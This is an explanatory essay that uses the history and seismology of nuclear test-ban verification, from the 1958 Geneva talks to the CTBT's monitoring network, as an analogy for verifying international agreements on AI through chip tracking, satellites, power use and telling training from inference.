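# Nuclear Test Detection as an Analogy for Verifying AI Capabilities and Designs

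## The test-ban problem and why it is compared with AI

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states not to explode nuclear devices, either at all or in certain places or above a certain size. Governments began negotiating such bans in 1955. The hardest question was usually how each side would know that the other had stopped testing. Several people who work on AI policy have recently returned to that question because they expect rules on dangerous AI to raise it too.

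By early 1963 the dispute had become very narrow, with the Soviet Union offering three on-site inspections a year on its territory and the United States and Britain asking for seven. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of doubtful events because seismographs, which record ground movements, could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In April President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the difference should not be impossible to resolve. They also admitted that the two sides had yet to agree on how an inspection would work (*Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963).

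They never agreed. In July Khrushchev proposed a ban that covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. According to the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, both sides thought their existing monitoring systems could police a ban in those three environments. The negotiators then needed only ten days. Underground testing stayed legal, and Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. They see no sign that the treaty held back the superpowers' weapons development.

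### The test bans and the language of verification

Three treaties set the main limits on testing.

- 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It sets up no international system of verification. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, which uses the treaty's other common name, explains that each party may watch the others by its own means.
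- 1974: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, limits underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy of a nuclear explosion, and a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Edward Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an account by one of its American negotiators, dates its entry into force to December 1990, sixteen years after signature.
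- 1996: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear test explosions. By the count in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by September 2026. It is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, the United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

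Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. For test bans, this involves two tasks that are easily confused. Detection is noticing that an event has happened, and identification is deciding what kind of event it was. In 1957 the United States carried out a small underground test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales, about ten earthquakes a day send out waves of comparable size, so a station that detects such waves must still identify whether they came from an earthquake or an explosion.

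A monitoring system's detection threshold is the size of the smallest event it reliably detects. Lowering the threshold lets the system detect smaller tests, but also more earthquakes, each of which may cause a false alarm, where an innocent event looks like a violation.

A state can gather evidence from outside another country through its national technical means, such as satellites, distant sensors and intelligence services, without that country's cooperation. On-site inspections need cooperation because inspectors must travel to the place where a suspicious event occurred or a declared activity goes on. For much of the negotiations, Moscow maintained that national technical means were enough. The Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin had already written to President Eisenhower in 1956 that a simple promise would be enough, since no state could explode a nuclear weapon without others recording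 it. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. The two men disagreed about the physics, but both based their arguments on whether a violation could be detected.

### The argument from test bans to AI

The AI rules now under discussion concern the largest and most capable models. The core of such a model is its weights, a vast collection of numbers that a program uses to turn an input into an output. A training run produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using data. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation this takes and the chips that do it. Running a finished model is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file.

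A law or treaty might apply only to training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. It might also require evaluations, which test what a model does. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether the model can do something harmful, such as help a person make a weapon.

This section lists each step of the argument from test bans beside the facts that would count for or against it.

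1. States accept only limits whose breach they can detect. The 1963 treaty fits, since it covered the environments that both sides believed they could police. A limit that states accepted without good means of checking it would count against the premise, and there is a candidate. In 1976, Ifft recalls, both superpowers agreed to observe the 150-kiloton limit while the treaty waited for ratification, without the exchange of data that everyone had thought essential to monitor it. Each could still estimate the other's yields from afar, though with a wide margin of error. Whether they kept to the limit is another matter: Ifft, writing decades later, still did not know if the Soviet Union had exceeded it, or how often the United States might have done so by accident.
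2. The capacity to detect has to come from research. If governments paid for better seismology with a ban in view, and the better seismology followed, the premise holds. If existing instruments would have done the job, or the science would have advanced at the same pace anyway, it fails. Richards and Zavales report a large rise in American funding around 1960, which owed something to the test ban and something to the wish to learn about foreign weapons. By the late 1960s, they find, monitoring had reached the level that Washington had wanted in 1963.
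3. AI has no comparable capacity. Here history is no help, and the test is what today's tools can do against a determined cheat. The premise would fail if satellites, inspectors and the security features of existing chips were already good enough.
4. Therefore governments and developers should build the capacity before the political opening comes. This follows only if the research takes longer than the opening will last. Long delays in building equipment would support it. A detection system that stood ready for decades while no government used it would weaken the case for hurry.

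Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that detection is necessary for an agreement, not that it is sufficient. The history suggests that it is not sufficient. The seismology that the US government wanted in 1963 existed by about 1970, but the comprehensive treaty did not come until 1996, and thirty years later it has still not entered into force.

Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that states could agree to ban underground nuclear tests because seismic monitoring can detect them. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Fist describes some 300 monitoring stations around the world that can pick up such tests, and says that no signatory to the ban has carried one out.

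The network, however, took its present form only after the treaty was signed, because the organisation that runs it was created with the signing. Before then, seismology already gave good reason to think that such a network would work. The restraint that Fist credits to the treaty has also come about without a binding treaty. North Korea, which never signed, is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. If detection helped, it helped to sustain a habit of not testing as much as it helped to enforce a law.

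The other specialist in the interview, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, puts more weight on timing. Egan thinks the technical work can start before governments decide what to restrict, but the tools need to be ready by the time they decide. Egan also thinks an opening may be close, and points to remarks about cooperation on safeguards that President Trump and the US Treasury secretary made after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

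Fist thinks that features in today's chips could support a workable verification scheme, but that a party willing to tamper with the chips could easily break it. Egan expects that hardening the equipment against such a party will take well over a year. Fist knows of fewer than 50 people who do the engineering. That is decent evidence for the premise that AI lacks the capacity for verification, although Fist also believes that human inspections, combined with existing chip features, might make a basic scheme possible within twelve months. Chips designed for the purpose would take longer. Manufacturers fix a design about a year before production starts, and Fist expects it to take at least another year for the new chips to make up most of the world's stock. This lead time is the best support in the interview for starting early.

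Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the conclusion, makes a similar case in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It was responding to a July 2026 appeal in which leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo takes as its models Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

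AI verification is also compared with missile inspections. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors waited outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. It credits these inspections with preserving a treaty between parties who did not trust each other. Arms control specialists often make a stronger claim about verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agreement is no stronger than the means of checking it. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) had already examined nuclear arms control for lessons that could apply to AI treaties.

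Jacob Steinhardt, of the AI research organisation Transluce, argues more broadly that measurement and falling costs are the main drivers of governance, with or without treaties. Infrared imaging made methane leaks from oil and gas operations measurable from space, and the European Union then required satellite-verified standards for the fossil fuels it imports. Routine genetic sequencing of bacteria let food authorities trace an outbreak to its source and recall the right product. During the COVID-19 pandemic, testing showed where the virus was spreading, and doctors and governments acted on the results. Steinhardt argues that nobody can properly enforce a legal duty to evaluate AI models until there are evaluations that a second party can repeat and compare.

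These cases are a good argument for measurement, but a weaker one for an agreement between the United States and China. The European Union can refuse a shipment of gas and a food agency can order a recall because each already has authority over the companies it measures, whereas nobody has that kind of authority over two nuclear powers.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who have both worked in the nuclear field, make the same distinction within that field and complain that people writing about AI often blur it. One kind of verification looks inside a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and its main task is to detect in time if a significant quantity of material goes missing. The other kind takes place between states that have made an arms agreement, and each party uses it to judge whether the other's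 behaviour fits that agreement. It can be extremely intrusive, as with the missile factory, or work entirely from a distance, as with the seismic stations.

The complaint has some basis. In their interview, Fist and Egan move between seismic stations and IAEA cameras and seals as if the same lesson came from both. For AI, the difference determines who does the checking and what happens after a violation. Inspectors who visit a company's data centre under national law are backed by a government, but a state that suspects a rival of a secret training run has only its own evidence and whatever access the rival has agreed to give. States are in this second position under a test ban, and the United States and China would be too under an AI treaty.

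Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, even when the technology was also limited. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) raises the prior question of whether the parties want restraint at all. Some strategic arms agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI might turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader may see no reason to accept monitoring, however good it is. Daley therefore applies the methods of arms control to AI but not its strategic logic, which seems the right way to use the comparison at the outset.

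### What a detection system for AI would look for

Much of the discussion about verifying AI is vague about what must be detected. A rule could apply to an activity, such as a large training run, or to a property of a finished model, such as the ability to help make a weapon, or it could forbid a design or a line of research. Amodo gives three examples of claims that a party might want to prove, which cover this range: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model running on them is one that has passed certain evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data.

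A large training run is the closest thing AI has to a nuclear explosion. It happens at a particular place and time and requires a lot of physical equipment. Daley uses the example of an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and let the other monitor it.

A rule of this sort also avoids having to judge intent. The 1963 treaty bans peaceful nuclear explosions along with weapons tests in the environments it covers because, according to the State Department's history, its drafters saw no easy way to tell the two apart. Negotiators in the 1970s instead treated any explosion inside a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. A compute threshold is equally blunt, since it covers harmless large runs and misses dangerous small ones.

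A seismologist can estimate the yield of an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can judge a model's skill at biology from the power consumption of a data centre. Inspectors have to question the model itself, so its owner must give them access or let them send in tests. Afterwards they need to know that the model in use is the one they examined, since its owner could have altered the weights. Attestation is meant to address this through a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what it has run. Egan notes that chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already have a protected area that can produce such statements, though the methods for using them to prove treaty compliance are at an early stage.

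Forbidden research is even harder to detect. The example many people have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Fist reports that the leading American laboratories believe they are not far from it. Much of the work would consist of ideas, code and experiments, and an outsider might see none of it.

Test bans did not detect designs either. Physicists in both countries could design whatever weapon they liked, but the bans relied on the expectation that they would eventually have to explode the device to find out whether it worked. Richards and Zavales quote Donald Kerr, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, on how closely testing and design are linked. A ban on some kind of AI research would need a similar step that researchers cannot skip and others can observe. A large training run may be that step for some research,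 but research that can be done without one would give monitors no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test.

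## How a nuclear explosion is detected, located, identified and measured

An underground explosion produces seismic waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. Analysts first pick a signal out of the background noise in those recordings. They then match signals from different stations to a single event and locate it. Next they decide what caused the event and, if it was an explosion, estimate its yield. When scientists from East and West first met in the summer of 1958 to discuss how well this would work for a test ban, they had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test of September 1957.

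Earthquakes and explosions both send out several kinds of wave.

- P-waves compress and stretch the rock as they pass, much as sound does to air. They are the fastest, so they reach a station first.
- S-waves travel more slowly and shake the rock at right angles to their path. Seismologists use the term "body waves" for P-waves and S-waves that pass through the Earth's deep interior.
- Surface waves spread over the ground like ripples on a pond, with about 20 seconds between one crest and the next.
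- Regional waves, which include P-waves and S-waves of their own, stay within the crust and the top of the mantle beneath it. They are strong up to about 1,200 km from a shallow source, but local geology alters them so much that they are hard to interpret.

Stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from the source record a weak P-wave or none, because a layer in the upper mantle slows the waves and spreads them out. Seismologists call this band the shadow zone. Farther out the waves are strong again, and according to the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) they lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 km. A country can therefore monitor tests in a large rival country from outside the rival's borders, and until 1987 the United States did most of its monitoring of foreign tests this way.

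### Picking a signal out of the noise

The US Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected the Rainier test. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that over 24 hours this recording shows many other signals of about the same strength, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have monitored such tests from Alaska.

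At the data centre that serves the CTBT, a computer currently detects signals by continuously comparing the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one, and it records a detection when their ratio passes a set value (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Filtering out the frequencies where noise is strongest improves detection. Because the method ignores the signal's shape, it works on any kind of event but can miss weaker ones that the shape could reveal.

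Much of the gain in sensitivity has come from arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over an area and wired to a common recorder. A wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time. When analysts shift the *N* recordings to line up the wave and add them together, the signal grows *N* times. Random noise partly cancels and grows only by the square root of *N*, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of √*N*. With 16 sensors the gain is a factor of four, or about 0.6 units of magnitude. The real gain is somewhat smaller, partly because the recordings never line up perfectly. The delays between sensors also show which direction the wave came from. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) counts more than 30 arrays in the treaty's network, 26 of them in Eurasia, ranging from about 200 metres to 42 km across.

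A newer technique uses the signal's shape. Analysts slide the recording of a known event along new data to look for a match. Kitov estimates that this improves detection by about a factor of ten, or one unit of magnitude. In earlier trials, analysts who reviewed the matches found events that met the data centre's own criteria but were missing from its bulletin, enough to increase the bulletin's total by 50 to 70 percent. The technique works only if the new event is close to the old one, within several kilometres for nearby stations and tens of kilometres for distant ones. It therefore suits an established test site or a busy earthquake zone, but helps much less with a first explosion in a place with no seismic history.

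### Matching signals and finding the source

A sensitive network records tens of thousands of signals a day. Each event produces several waves, which reach each station at different times, and waves from separate events overlap. A program at the data centre searches for a place and time of origin that would explain a group of arrivals, and analysts review the resulting list of events. Kitov reports that about 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin start from that automatic list, while analysts build the rest by other means. The National Academy reports that the centre's prototype could not match 40 percent or more of its detections to any event, mostly because the events were too small for three stations to record.

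The automatic list contains many false events, in which unrelated signals happen to fit a common source. If such an event had really occurred, some other station should also have recorded it. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes how experienced analysts use these missing detections to reject false events, and tries to build the same reasoning into the automatic stage.

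To locate an event, seismologists compare the times at which its waves reached different stations. The calculation depends on how fast the waves travelled, which varies by region. On 10 December 1961, the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres down in a salt formation in New Mexico. Because of this variation in wave speed, the seismic estimate put it at a depth of about 130 km. Nobody can drill that deep, so on this evidence analysts would have classed Gnome as an earthquake. Soviet negotiators had proposed limiting any inspection to 200 square kilometres around the estimated position, and Gnome would have lain outside that area.

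Seismologists can correct for regional differences by recording events whose true position they know. In 1961, however, the West had no such events to use in the countries it most wanted to monitor. Richards and Zavales think that seismology lost much of its credibility with the people who had to decide on a treaty because of results like these.

The CTBT limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so seismologists now aim to be 90 percent confident that an event lies within an area no larger than that. More stations and repeated events can narrow the location further, as North Korea's tests show. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), the area of uncertainty shrank from 800 square kilometres to about 100 over the series.

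### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1958, the scientists at Geneva accepted only the direction of the first motion as a test of whether a seismic signal came from an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so its P-wave should begin by lifting the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first motion is upward at some stations and downward at others.

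This test determined the size of the network. Delegates to the Conference of Experts, which ran from 1 July to 21 August, agreed that at least five stations must record a clear first motion before anyone could rule an event an earthquake. Small events give a clear first motion only at nearby stations, so a ban that covered smaller explosions needed stations closer together. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA declassified in 1993, the delegates began with a target of 1 kiloton but gave it up when the Western estimate came to about 650 stations. The British delegate William Penney then proposed a smaller network, and both sides agreed to recommend a version of it.

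| Network | Size | Events it was expected to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Seismographs already in place (Western estimate) | existing stations | 5% at 1 kt and above, 50% at 5 kt and above, 90% at 20 kt and above |
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 posts | meant for 1 kt, but too sparse by Western criteria |
| American estimate | about 650 stations | 90% at 1 kt and above |
| Agreed plan | 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships | 90% at 5 kt and above, few at 1 kt |

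Each land post was to have some 30 specialists, about ten seismographs, and instruments to detect sound, radio signals and radioactive debris. The posts were to stand up to 1,000 km apart in earthquake regions and up to 1,700 km apart elsewhere on the continents. Inspectors would still have had to investigate the events that the network could not identify.

The United States lost confidence in the plan within a few months. Further underground tests in Nevada in October 1958 persuaded American seismologists that a first motion had to be three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice as strong. On that basis, they said, the agreed network would identify 90 percent of events only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more. First motion is hard to read because a P-wave usually grows out of the background as a small oscillation, so an analyst often cannot tell whether the first movement was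 up or down. Western delegates had also pointed out that someone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, which made stations controlled by a suspected violator useless for this purpose.

Seismologists eventually distinguished explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Among events with regional waves of the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions. Seismologists turned this into a routine test. They calculate a body-wave magnitude, *m*<sub>b</sub>, from each event's P-waves and a surface-wave magnitude, *M*<sub>s</sub>, from its surface waves. For the same *m*<sub>b</sub>, an explosion has a much lower *M*<sub>s</sub> than an earthquake.

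A 1971 study plotted the two magnitudes for events in Nevada. The earthquakes fell along one line and the nuclear explosions along another, 0.8 units lower in surface-wave magnitude. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the explosions' surface waves were weaker by a factor of 10<sup>0.8</sup>, or about six. The lines did not converge for smaller events, so the test should work on those too, provided instruments could detect their surface waves.

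By then the treaty was eight years old. Brune's paper appeared in June 1963, a month before the final negotiations in Moscow, and other seismologists established the comparison of magnitudes only later in the decade. Lynn Sykes and colleagues later showed that they could identify 90 percent of events at magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes from location alone, because they were deeper than 30 km or more than 25 km out to sea. Comparing magnitudes identified all the rest. Monitors would still have needed more stations in Eurasia to police an underground ban this way.

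The surface-wave test usually can't be used much below magnitude 4, because the surface waves are too weak for distant stations to record. It can also misclassify a mine collapse as an explosion. Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing* describes three such cases, one in 1989 and two in 1995. The direction of first motion, which had failed as a general rule, showed that all three were collapses, because the ground had first moved inward, as it does when a mine falls in.

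For smaller events, seismologists compare regional P-waves with regional S-waves at high frequencies, because explosions typically produce stronger P-waves than S-waves and earthquakes typically do the reverse. In August 1997, a shock of magnitude 3.5 under the Kara Sea, near Russia's old Arctic test site, raised the question of whether Russia had broken the treaty it had just signed. The surface waves were too small to measure, but the ratio of P-waves to S-waves, together with an aftershock, showed that the shock was an earthquake. This method needs recordings from within about 1,600 km, and ideally recordings of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the same region for comparison. Without those earlier recordings, it can be slow. Seismologists took several months to show that an event of about magnitude 2.5 near the same test site on 31 December 1992 was an earthquake.

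Mine blasts pose a different problem because they are also explosions. Commercial blasting usually consists of many small charges fired in sequence, and high-frequency recordings show the sequence. But a single chemical charge fired deep enough produces the same seismic signal as a small nuclear explosion. In that case, only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear.

Recent work has made it easier to tell larger explosions from earthquakes. *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, by a group led by Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University, classifies events by their moment tensor, six numbers that describe how the rock at the source moved. The researchers scaled every set of numbers to the same overall size, which leaves only the pattern of movement and makes each event a point on a six-dimensional sphere.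 They found that earthquakes and explosions form elongated clusters on this sphere, not the round ones earlier methods assumed, and used the clusters' true shape to calculate the probability that an event belongs to each. The method correctly classified 138 of 140 explosions in the western United States, 98 percent of the earthquakes, and all six North Korean tests. EarthSky's *Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable* (2024) puts the previous success rate for the American explosions at 82 percent and reports that several older methods failed on North Korea's 2017 test, despite its yield of at least 100 kilotons.

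Even with a 98 percent success rate for earthquakes, the method could raise about 1,200 false alarms a year, since the National Academy counts about 60,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more annually and the method would misjudge 2 percent of them. Monitors could rule out many of these by their depth and location, but they would still have to use the method alongside other tests, as its inventors expect.

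Records of past events at a site also help to identify a new one. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compares the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near China's Lop Nor test site with those from past nuclear tests and earthquakes in the area, and finds that they resemble those from the earthquakes. Researchers still set off their own explosions to study the signals. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 that the US Energy Department intended to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

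### Estimating yield

Seismologists convert an explosion's body-wave magnitude, *m*, into its yield in kilotons, *Y*, with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*. They derive the constants *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield, but in 1960 the Americans had very few such explosions to work from, all in Nevada.

The choice of constants had political consequences because it affected estimates of how large an explosion a proposed test ban would allow. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold the following month, but not the accompanying inspections. The estimated yield at the threshold is 10^((4.75 − *a*)/*b*).

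| Formula | Working for *m* = 4.75 | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| American formula of 1960: *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y* | log *Y* = 0.85 ÷ (2/3) ≈ 1.28 | about 19 kt |
| Nevada, published in 1981: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | log *Y* = 0.83 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.02 | about 10 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, published in 1992: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | log *Y* = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | about 2.5 kt |

The limit that the American negotiators offered would have held typical American tests in Nevada to about 10 kilotons and typical Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, the site in Kazakhstan that became the main Soviet test site, to about 2.5 kilotons. The negotiators believed that the limit was 19 or 20 kilotons for both sides.

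The main reason is that some rock near an explosion turns more of its energy into seismic waves, and some rock along the waves' path absorbs less of them. Gnome, a 3-kiloton test in salt, gave the Americans their first clear warning of this. They had expected an explosion in salt to produce a signal about two and a half times smaller than one in tuff, the softer volcanic rock of the Nevada tests. Instead, Gnome produced larger signals than Logan, a 5-kiloton test in tuff, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. The Soviets had offered a similar hint in 1960, when they reported that 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton explosion would under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, declined to believe the report without more details. According to Richards and Zavales, the reported result is about what today's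 formulas predict.

The shadow zone contributed to the confusion. The Americans calculated the magnitudes of Logan and of Blanca, a 19-kiloton test in the same series, by averaging the readings from all stations, including those in the shadow zone. Soviet scientists objected that the weak readings there would pull the average down. Their objection had merit, since the 1960 formula gives Blanca a magnitude of 4.75, while the later Nevada formula gives 4.96. The lower figure made underground tests look harder to distinguish from earthquakes, which are more common at lower magnitudes.

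Even with the right formula, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in estimated yield. American seismologists put Rainier at magnitude 4.06, give or take 0.4. Under the 1960 formula, a change of 0.4 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of four. The two governments settled much of the argument about their test sites only through the close cooperation that followed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

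### The International Monitoring System

The CTBT's own network, the International Monitoring System, combines four technologies. Seismic stations monitor for underground explosions. Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, where the sound of even a few kilograms of TNT exploding can carry a long way. Infrasound stations measure changes in air pressure at frequencies too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test. The design calls for 170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic, 60 infrasound and 80 radionuclide stations, and 16 laboratories to analyse the samples, according to the National Academy's report and the *International Monitoring System Map* published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of these 337 facilities.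 The hydroacoustic network has since reached full coverage for the first time, according to the CTBTO's news item *HA08 North repaired*.

The system has 170 seismic stations, the same total as in the Geneva plan. Fifty primary stations send data continuously to the centre in Vienna. The other 120, called auxiliary stations, also record continuously but send data only when the centre requests it for a particular period. The system therefore detects events using only the primary stations, and uses the auxiliary stations to help locate and identify them. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 primary stations to perform better than people in 1960 hoped 170 would. The Vienna centre screens out events that are clearly natural and leaves each government to judge whether any of the others was a nuclear test.

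The CTBTO's Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, puts the present threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT (half a kiloton). In the organisation's statement of 6 February 2026, he describes this as the size of explosion the system can detect, but in its statement of 17 February 2026, it is the size the system can identify as consistent with a nuclear explosion. The National Academy gives a much lower figure for detection alone. It expected the finished primary network to detect explosions of 30 to 60 tons in most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa, if the device was packed tightly into hard rock.

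Identification needs a stronger signal than detection, which probably explains part of the difference. The routine bulletin also misses many small events. Kitov estimates that it is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0 in a wide area around Lop Nor. By the two hard-rock formulas that the National Academy uses, that magnitude corresponds to a yield of about 250 to 400 tons, which is much closer to Floyd's figure.

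The detection threshold changes from minute to minute, so no single number describes it fully. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that recalculates it every ten seconds, as the magnitude at which at least three stations would detect an event with 90 percent confidence. Large earthquakes raise the threshold because they mask smaller signals. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen in March 2025, the threshold rose markedly for about half an hour at four former test sites. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka that July degraded the system for several hours. Most estimates of the network's sensitivity have been theoretical, but *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability* (Pennington, 2025) describes work at Lawrence Livermore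 National Laboratory to measure it from real data.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in October 2006, was the hardest, with a yield below a kiloton. Stations around the world recorded it, but seismologists needed regional recordings to show that it was an explosion. Radioactive material that reached a station in Canada then helped to confirm that it was nuclear. The test site was already under suspicion and the region has many instruments, so this is evidence of what the system can do in favourable conditions. By contrast, stations that had recorded a large Indian test on 11 May 1998 detected nothing from the two small tests that India announced on 13 May. Any signal must have been at least 500 times smaller than the earlier test's.

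Distant stations can miss small nuclear explosions. Western seismologists had documented most of the tests at Semipalatinsk from outside the Soviet Union. When regional recordings became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, they found another 26 nuclear explosions there, most of them below a kiloton.

A dispute over China shows why the detection threshold still matters. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw put its magnitude at about 2.75. That corresponds to a yield of 5 to 22 tons in hard rock, though a muffled explosion could be larger. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events near Lop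 Nor, 12 seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test, but that these data alone were not enough to determine their cause. In an NPR report on Connecticut Public (2026), Dando could neither confirm nor deny a test.

Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June by matching them with past events, and found 30 events in the wider region, only one of which is in the official bulletin. Twenty of them occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry, but analysts have yet to review them. China denies the accusation. Floyd says the CTBT provides mechanisms for resolving disputed claims like this one, but states cannot use them until the treaty enters into force.

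## What a large AI training run reveals: chips, power and computation

Governments can argue about the two small events near Lop Nor because stations in other countries recorded them. A training run sends no comparable signal across a border. It uses a large number of chips, which draw a lot of electricity and exchange data in a regular pattern, but a monitor has to be inside the data centre to observe most of this.

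| Observable | Where the monitor must be | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | at the factories, or with access to the makers' records | how many chips a country could have | where they are now and what they run |
| Buildings | in orbit | that a large site with a heavy power supply exists | what the chips inside are calculating |
| Power use | at the cable feeding the site, or beside the chip | that chips are working in a pattern typical of training | how large the training run is |
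| Traffic between chips | on the network inside the site | whether the data exchanged fit the declared work | anything outside the sample |
| Activity counters | on the chip | whether the chip is training a model | whether the readings are genuine |

### Chips and buildings

Chips are easier to count than power or computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, and that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that are hard to copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

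*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Several data centres can train one model together, so a search for one huge building could miss the run. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Inspections could begin almost immediately if governments allowed them, but location checks need chips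 with better protection against tampering.

Chips already in use are a problem for either method, because inspectors would have to trace many of them after they had been shipped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

A count of a country's chips gives an upper limit on how much computation it can do. Counting chips is more like the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material than like seismology. The count alone can rule out a violation only if the country has too few chips to commit one, so it can't rule one out for the United States or China, which both have enough.

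Satellites are the closest counterpart to distant seismic stations, because a state can use them without another state's permission. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that such unilateral methods can show broadly what another state has invested in compute and power, but that no state can reliably learn in detail what another's chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues treat satellite and infrared images as a supplement, because a state could build data centres underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of facility. An image of a visible data centre doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, so its main use is in deciding where to send inspectors.

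### Telling training from inference

Many proposed rules restrict large training runs but leave inference unrestricted. The same chips can usually do both, but the two kinds of work differ physically. In each step of training, the chips run the model on some data, calculate how every weight contributed to its errors, and then adjust the weights. Inference needs only the first operation. When thousands of chips train one model, they also have to stop at each step to exchange results. Their power use therefore rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second.

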